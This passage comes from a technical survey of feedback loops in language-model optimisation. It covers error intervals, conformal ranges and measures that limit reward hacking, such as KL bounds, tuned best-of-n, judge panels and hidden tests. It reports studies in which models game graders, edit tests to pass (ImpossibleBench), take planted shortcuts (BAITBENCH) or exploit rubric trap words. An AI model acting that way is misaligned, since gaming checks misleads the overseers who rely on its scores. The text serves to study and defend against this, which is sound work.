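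The method needs an extra deployment for each setting, which is practical for a pass mark or a selection rule with a few parameters. It doesn't work for a prompt, because even a one-word change can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues experimented with the router that chose between a fast and a slow mode. They already knew how the settings affected that choice, so they didn't need to perturb the router.

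Perturbing a loop measures how strongly it reacts, which doesn't show whether the model is gaming its grader. Loop B, for example, has zero sensitivity if its grader and tasks are fixed, even though most of its final answers are wrong. The operator can still use a measured sensitivity to judge whether the mathematics of stable points is relevant and how uncertain the loop's settings are.

### Errors that carry over between rounds

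An ordinary confidence interval leaves out the error that each version in a performative loop carries over from the one before. Gao and colleagues' calculation of that error, described earlier for a single setting, also works for several. A covariance matrix then records how uncertain each setting is and which errors tend to occur together. After each refit, the new covariance combines the previous covariance, transformed by how strongly each deployed setting affects each refitted one, with the sampling error from the new data.

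The researchers then widened the interval to allow for how far the loop may still be from the stable point. They compared three kinds of intervals in simulations and in the routing experiment. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals, or the equivalent regions for several settings, contained the stable point. "Feedback" means the largest share of an error that a refit passes on to the next version.

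| Setting | Feedback | Single fit to the first data | Latest round's error only | Inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.01 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Language-model routing | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Support for students | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |

A single fit does badly in every setting, but ignoring inherited error matters only when feedback is strong. With feedback of 0.57, inherited error eventually makes the standard error about 22% larger. In the routing experiment, it makes almost no difference, and the intervals cover the stable point more than 95% of the time because the width added to them is conservative. The experiment therefore shows that repeated retraining helps reach the stable point, but it doesn't show that correcting for inherited error helps.

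### Prediction ranges at a stable point

An operator may care more about how far to trust individual predictions than about a system's settings. Conformal prediction gives each prediction a range that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a judge predicts users' ratings, and the operator wants the range to contain the actual rating 90% of the time. The operator takes 99 recent answers, measures the judge's error on each, and finds the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.8, each range extends 0.8 above and below the prediction.

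The guarantee assumes that new answers and ratings come from the same distribution as those 99. Retraining the judge can violate this assumption by changing the answers that users see. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies when the ranges remain valid at a stable point. It measures sensitivity by L, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor.

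The method first retrains the predictor until it is close to stable, then fixes that version, deploys it and collects fresh data to set the ranges. If the predictor is a distance d from the stable point, coverage at the stable point falls short of the target by at most L × d. For example, with a target of 90%, L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, the ranges contain the outcome at least 88% of the time at the stable point.

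Stronger feedback increases the amount of data needed for this accuracy. Suppose the chance of a thumbs up is a + Lθ, where θ is the predicted chance. The stable prediction is then a/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, changing a from 0.050 to 0.051 moves the stable prediction from 0.50 to 0.51, so an error in the estimate of a produces an error ten times as large in the stable prediction. Since cutting an error to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data, the sample size needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9.

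The formula gives the rate of growth, not an exact sample size. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations, the sample needed to bring the shortfall below 2 percentage points was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. Going from no feedback to L = 0.5 multiplied the required sample by about 2.6 instead of 4, because the constant 97 doesn't depend on feedback.

When L is 1 or more, no method with a limited sample can guarantee useful ranges for every loop. Suppose the chance of a thumbs up is always slightly higher than predicted in one loop and always slightly lower in another. Retraining pushes the prediction close to 100% in the first loop and close to 0% in the second. For any sample size, the initial difference between the loops can be too small to detect, even though they need opposite predictions once they settle. An operator who knows more about a particular loop with strong feedback may still be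 able to predict it.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also used real credit records with simulated applicants who adapted to the model. As applicants adapted more strongly, the coverage of ranges based on old data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining and then collecting fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but made the ranges much wider.

Gao and colleagues' intervals describe where repeated refitting to the measured loss will settle, and the conformal ranges describe the outcome the operator records. Neither shows that the loss or the outcome reflects what people want.

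Certifying real quality requires some independent labels. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Gao and colleagues extend to performative loops, could give more precise estimates from the same number of these labels. The operator takes a model's labels for a large sample and corrects them using a small sample that people have also labelled. Suppose the graders in loops A and B each score 10,000 answers, and experts check another 200 from each loop. In the final round of loop A, the grader overstates the share of correct answers by 5 points. Subtracting this error gives an estimate of 73% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 from the experts' sample alone. In loop B, the correction is 37 points and the estimate is 41%. Its standard error is about 3.4 points, almost the same as from the experts' sample alone, because the grader has been gamed so heavily that its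 10,000 scores add almost nothing to the expert checks.

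## Limiting how far gaming can go

Expert checks find gaming after it has happened, and few operators can afford them in every round. Operators can also restrict a loop in advance by limiting how far the model's behaviour can change, how extensively the loop searches and how fast it updates, or by making the evaluator harder to fool. Each measure works only under certain conditions, and several restrict good changes as much as bad ones.

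### Staying close to a trusted version

A model that behaves almost exactly like a trusted baseline can't game its evaluator much more than the baseline does. Wahi makes this precise by measuring distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

d = the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the new version's probability of giving output y, p₀(y) is the baseline's, and the average is over the new version's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, if the new version drops answers that held half of the baseline's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its distance from the baseline is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

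If the evaluator's error on any output (its score minus the true value) always lies within a range of width M, the average error can differ from the baseline's by at most M√(d/2). This is because moving probability between outputs changes the average error by at most M times the amount moved, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that amount to √(d/2). The average error can never change by more than M, so the bound is useless once d reaches 2 nats.

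Wahi also gives a more general bound, which assumes a known ceiling on the evaluator's average error at each distance. The bound doesn't provide a way to find that ceiling for a real evaluator.

A small counterexample shows that the bound can't rank methods by risk. In it, three outputs are all worthless, but the evaluator gives the second one a score of 1.

| Version | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Distance (nats) | Average overstatement |
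|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| A | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| B | 33.3% | 40% | 26.7% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Version A moves about 20 times as far as version B, but it moves away from the evaluator's mistake, while B moves towards it.

Optimisation can make a model much worse without moving it far from the baseline if the exploit is already common. In Wahi's example, a scorer overrates a worthless output that makes up half of all first drafts. A tightly restricted form of optimisation then lowers the average true value from 0.31 to 0.04, even though the resulting version is only about 0.44 nats from the baseline.

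Operators of prompt optimisers often limit the number of edits instead, but this doesn't limit d. One edit can replace a large block of text, and if the limit applies per round, small edits can add up over many rounds. Limiting edits makes changes easier to review, but only testing the model can show how much its behaviour has changed.

### Taking fewer samples

Selection is easier to bound, because the system can return only answers that the model would have given anyway. With n samples, best-of-n moves behaviour by at most

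log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. It is exact when scores never tie and no single answer is likely. If u is an answer's rank by score, from 0 to 1, selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among the selected answers, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

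Many papers used the formula as the exact distance in every case. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as the system draws more samples. The formula is most accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n draws.

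Even a small distance still allows rare exploits. Suppose an exploit appears with probability 0.001 in each draw and gets the highest score, so the system returns it whenever it appears. The probability that it appears at least once in n draws is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Samples (n) | Distance bound (nats) | Runs that return the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% |
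| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% |

Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 1,000 roughly triples the distance bound but makes the exploit 40 times as common. Even with 16 samples, the system would return the exploit in about 160 of 10,000 requests.

The bound also measures distance from the sampling model with its current prompt. If a revised prompt raises the exploit's probability to 5% per draw, best-of-16 returns it in 56% of runs, but the bound is still 1.84 nats. As Wahi points out, KL distances don't simply add up, so an operator has to test the prompt and the selection rule together.

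The calculation assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to loops where the model sees its earlier scores. In the checklist task, for instance, gpt-4o-mini found the exploit only when it could reflect on earlier failures. A cap on revisions therefore limits gaming less than the same cap on independent samples.

### Tuning how much the score decides

Some selection usually helps, so the operator needs to know when to stop. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) rank a model's answers by proxy score and find four patterns in how true quality changes along the ranking.

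| Quality near the bottom, as scores rise | Quality near the top, as scores rise | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Keeps helping |
| Rises | Falls | Helps, then harms |
| Falls | Rises | Harms, then helps |
| Falls | Falls | Harms from the start |

Their theorem states that, for any bounded measure of quality, average quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. This is too strong. Suppose answers are ranked by score from 0 to 1, and an answer of rank u has a true quality of u − u¹⁰ + ½u¹⁰⁰. Quality rises with the score at both ends of the ranking, so the theorem implies that stronger selection should keep helping. But quality dips near the top, so average quality rises from 0.41 with one sample to 0.53 with three, falls to 0.31 with 50, and rises again to 0.46 with 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality itself changes direction at most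 once along the ranking.

Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best strength of selection. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and trusted scores, which might come from experts or from a judge too expensive for daily use. It then calculates where the average trusted score stops rising. In Wahi's example, in which a nearly worthless output gets a perfect score, the best number of samples is eight.

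HedgeTune can also tune two gentler kinds of selection. Soft best-of-n returns an answer with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so λ = 0 ignores the scores and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, a higher score no longer goes with higher quality among the returned answers. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and needs only one setting. When scores are spread evenly, its distance is within 0.007 nats of the minimum any method needs to reach the same average score.

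In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores were treated as the true reward. Tuning again avoided the decline in true reward, and where the proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was not to select.

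The calibration can miss rare exploits. An exploit that has a 0.001 probability of appearing in each answer has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000 answers. The tuned setting also becomes outdated when the prompt, the tasks or the evaluator changes, so a loop that changes any of these has to repeat the calibration. Plotting average quality over the whole range of strengths would be safer than searching for one turning point, because there may be several.

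### Fewer rounds and gentler updates

Limiting the number of rounds gives the model fewer chances to learn how its evaluator scores. The benefit may be modest, since most of the cheating in *ImpossibleBench* occurred without repeated submissions. With stricter rules for accepting changes, a loop keeps fewer of them, but an exploit that reliably raises the score will still pass.

When users or engineers react to the model, updates can also overshoot, and smaller steps correct this. In the earlier example, where raising a setting by one unit lowered its best-scoring value by 1.5, the loop settled if only half of the data caught up each round. Moving the setting only halfway to its refitted value each round has the same effect. But if raising the setting by one unit raises its best-scoring value by 1.5, smaller steps only slow the drift. Half steps still multiply the distance from the stable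 point by 1.25 each round.

Developers can also release the model after several training steps instead of after every one. Anagnostides and colleagues mention earlier work in which learning became more stable when the model and the data changed at clearly different speeds. But if the evaluator stays fixed, slower updates delay gaming but don't prevent it.

Regularisation can restore the convergence condition itself (ε below γ/β, where γ is the curvature of the loss). Perdomo and colleagues show that a developer can supply missing curvature by adding a penalty for moving away from a starting version θ₀:

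new loss = old loss + (α/2) × (distance from θ₀)²

In the earlier example of answer length, refits jumped between the shortest and longest possible answers. With α = 0.1, each refit gives θ₀ − 0.1θ. Starting from a length of 0.9, successive refits give 0.81, 0.819 and then about 0.818, so the swings disappear.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, when ε is below 1 and the range of settings is bounded, a suitable penalty leads to a stable point whose performative risk is near the lowest possible. The excess risk is of order √ε/(1 − ε). Here the excess is only 0.007, but the original loop's stable length was 0, and the penalised loop stays close to where it began.

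Anagnostides and colleagues object that extra regularisation can eliminate desirable equilibria. For example, when users' preferred level of enthusiasm was 1 + 1.5θ, the only stable level was −2, where users would get exactly what they preferred. With squared-error loss and a penalty of α = 2 for moving away from 0, each refit sets the level to half of what users prefer, and the loop converges to 2. Users there prefer a level of 4, so a refit without the penalty would immediately move away from 2.

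A penalty doesn't correct a wrong objective either. In the audit example with a gradual reaction, the loop settled with gaming in 50% of answers. The same penalty lowers this to 30% if it is measured from a version that never games, but raises it to 70% if it is measured from a version that always games. The penalty would also hold back a real improvement as strongly as it holds back gaming.

Most of this applies only to continuous settings, such as weights or the strength of a selection rule, and not to prompts.

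### Making the evaluator harder to exploit

Having the evaluator check more aspects of the work changes the objective directly, and even a partial check can help. In Wang and Huang's model, the Costco agent lost 5.1% of the value of its work because the grader checked documentation but not the realism of the forecasts. If the grader also checked realism at half weight, the agent would put 64% of its effort into documentation and 36% into realism, and the loss would fall to 1.0%.

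Another approach is to average the scores of several judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps when the judges share mistakes. If each of J judges has an error variance of σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging ten judges reduces the error variance by only 45%, less than the 50% reduction from averaging two independent judges. Adding more correlated judges can never reduce it by more than 50%.

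If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and the judges have no shared bias on the task as a whole, the top score among K answers is too high by at most √(2v log K) on average. For σ = 0.1 and K = 16, this limit is 0.24 with one judge and 0.17 with ten. Raising K to 1,000 raises the limit for ten judges to 0.28, which more than cancels the benefit of the panel.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates flattering answers by 0.3, their scores are the same as if flattering answers really were 0.3 better, and only evidence from outside the panel can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to searches that adjust to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors stay equally well behaved after each adjustment. This condition fails when the model learns what its judges overrate.

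Rotating the judge's prompt is an alternative that takes fewer resources. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, picks a judge prompt at random for every call so that a model can't adapt to one fixed wording. Over many rounds, though, a loop that keeps higher-scoring versions will favour whatever scores well on average across the prompts, including answers that exploit a bias all the prompts share. Rotation also adds noise to each comparison. *AgentTune* separately caps a judge's score at 0.2 if an answer has no words in common with the documents the agent retrieved. This catches a completely unsupported answer, but a fabricated one could avoid the cap by including a single word from those documents.

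Restricting access has a larger measured effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from coding agents cut successful cheating to near zero on large software tasks. It also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, because honest programmers use tests too. Making the tests readable but not editable restored that performance. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code to fit a particular test. Both measures make cheating harder, and hiding the tests does so more. Giving an essay's judge and author separate contexts serves a similar purpose.

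Written rules are easier to add but less dependable. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compared agents with and without a written validity rule. The rule lowered GPT-5.4's rate of gaming from 62.2% to 37.8%. The next largest drop was Claude Sonnet's, from 73.9% to 65.0%. DeepSeek's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, but each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the rise may be due to chance. The average across all seven agents fell from 60% to 54%.

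### Letting the model correct its specification

A model that can exploit a flawed rubric may also be able to repair it. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, tested this with a procedure in four steps:

1. The model answers a task using the rubric it has been given.
2. It critiques its answer against the same rubric.
3. With all of this in context, it rewrites the rubric.
4. It answers the task again, using only the new rubric.

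The new rubric can then serve for other tasks of the same type, so the extra cost needn't recur with every request.

For the writing tasks, Gallego added fake scoring code to each rubric that supposedly gave the maximum score to any text containing an irrelevant word such as "exorbitant". On average, five models used the trap word in 59% of their first answers and in 3.2% of their answers after they rewrote the rubric. Just telling them not to game the rubric left the rate at about 42%. A separate judge, scoring against the rubric without the trap, rated the final answers at least as good as the first ones. In coding tasks with a similar trap in the agent's instruction file, the rate fell from 69% to zero, but the test covered only eight tasks for each of two agents.

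The writing experiment may overstate the models' ability to recognise a flaw. The fake code was marked internal and not for release, and the researcher then asked for a version of the rubric to use with other models. A model could have removed the code because of that label, without recognising that the code rewarded the wrong thing. The first prompt also told the models to maximise their score, so the 59% doesn't measure how often they would game a rubric without that instruction.

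Gallego acknowledges that real flaws are often subtler than planted ones. A criterion such as "sourced or justified" looks reasonable, and a model that has just padded its justification may write a critique that defends the padding and leave the criterion unchanged.

The procedure also changes only the rubric that the model reads. If a separate grader keeps using the old rubric, the trap word still earns a higher score, and a loop that selects on that score will bring the word back. If the grader adopts the new rubric automatically, the model can make the rubric easier to satisfy. It would be safer to require a person or an independent check to approve the rewrite before the grader uses it.

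### Which limits suit which loops

The table compares the main limits across the three kinds of loop.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it assumes | Fixed evaluator | Responsive environment | Repaired evaluator | Tested on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a baseline | Added evaluator error | Acceptable baseline, errors within a known range | Applies | Only until tasks or ratings shift | Only until the next repair | Bound: worked examples only |
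| Fewer samples | Distance and the chance of a rare exploit | Independent draws | Applies | Exploits may become more common | Exploits may change | Yes, small models |
| Tuned selection | Harm from selecting too strongly | Trusted scores that include the exploits | Applies | Needs recalibration | Needs recalibration | Yes, small models |
| Fewer rounds | Chances to learn from feedback | Exploits take time to find | Applies | Also limits reactions | Also limits reactions | Yes, with a modest effect |
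| Slower updates | Overshooting | Reaction opposes the change | Only delays gaming | Can stop cycles | Can stop cycles | No, simulated loan applicants |
| Regularisation | Movement from a baseline | Continuous settings, good baseline | Limits good and bad changes | Can restore convergence | Can restore convergence | Only in a router between two modes |
| Panel of judges | Errors particular to one judge | Partly independent errors | Applies | Doesn't stop the model steering users | Needs recalibration | Yes, with best-of-n |
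| Rotated judge prompts | Adaptation to one wording | Prompts with different flaws | Applies | Doesn't affect user ratings | Applies | Built into *AgentTune* |
| Hidden or read-only tests | Access to the evaluator | Feedback doesn't reveal the tests | Applies | Doesn't affect user ratings | Applies | Yes, coding agents |
| Self-corrected specification | Flaws in the written rubric | Model recognises the flaw | Only if the grader adopts the change | Doesn't affect user ratings | Can propose repairs | Yes, with planted flaws |
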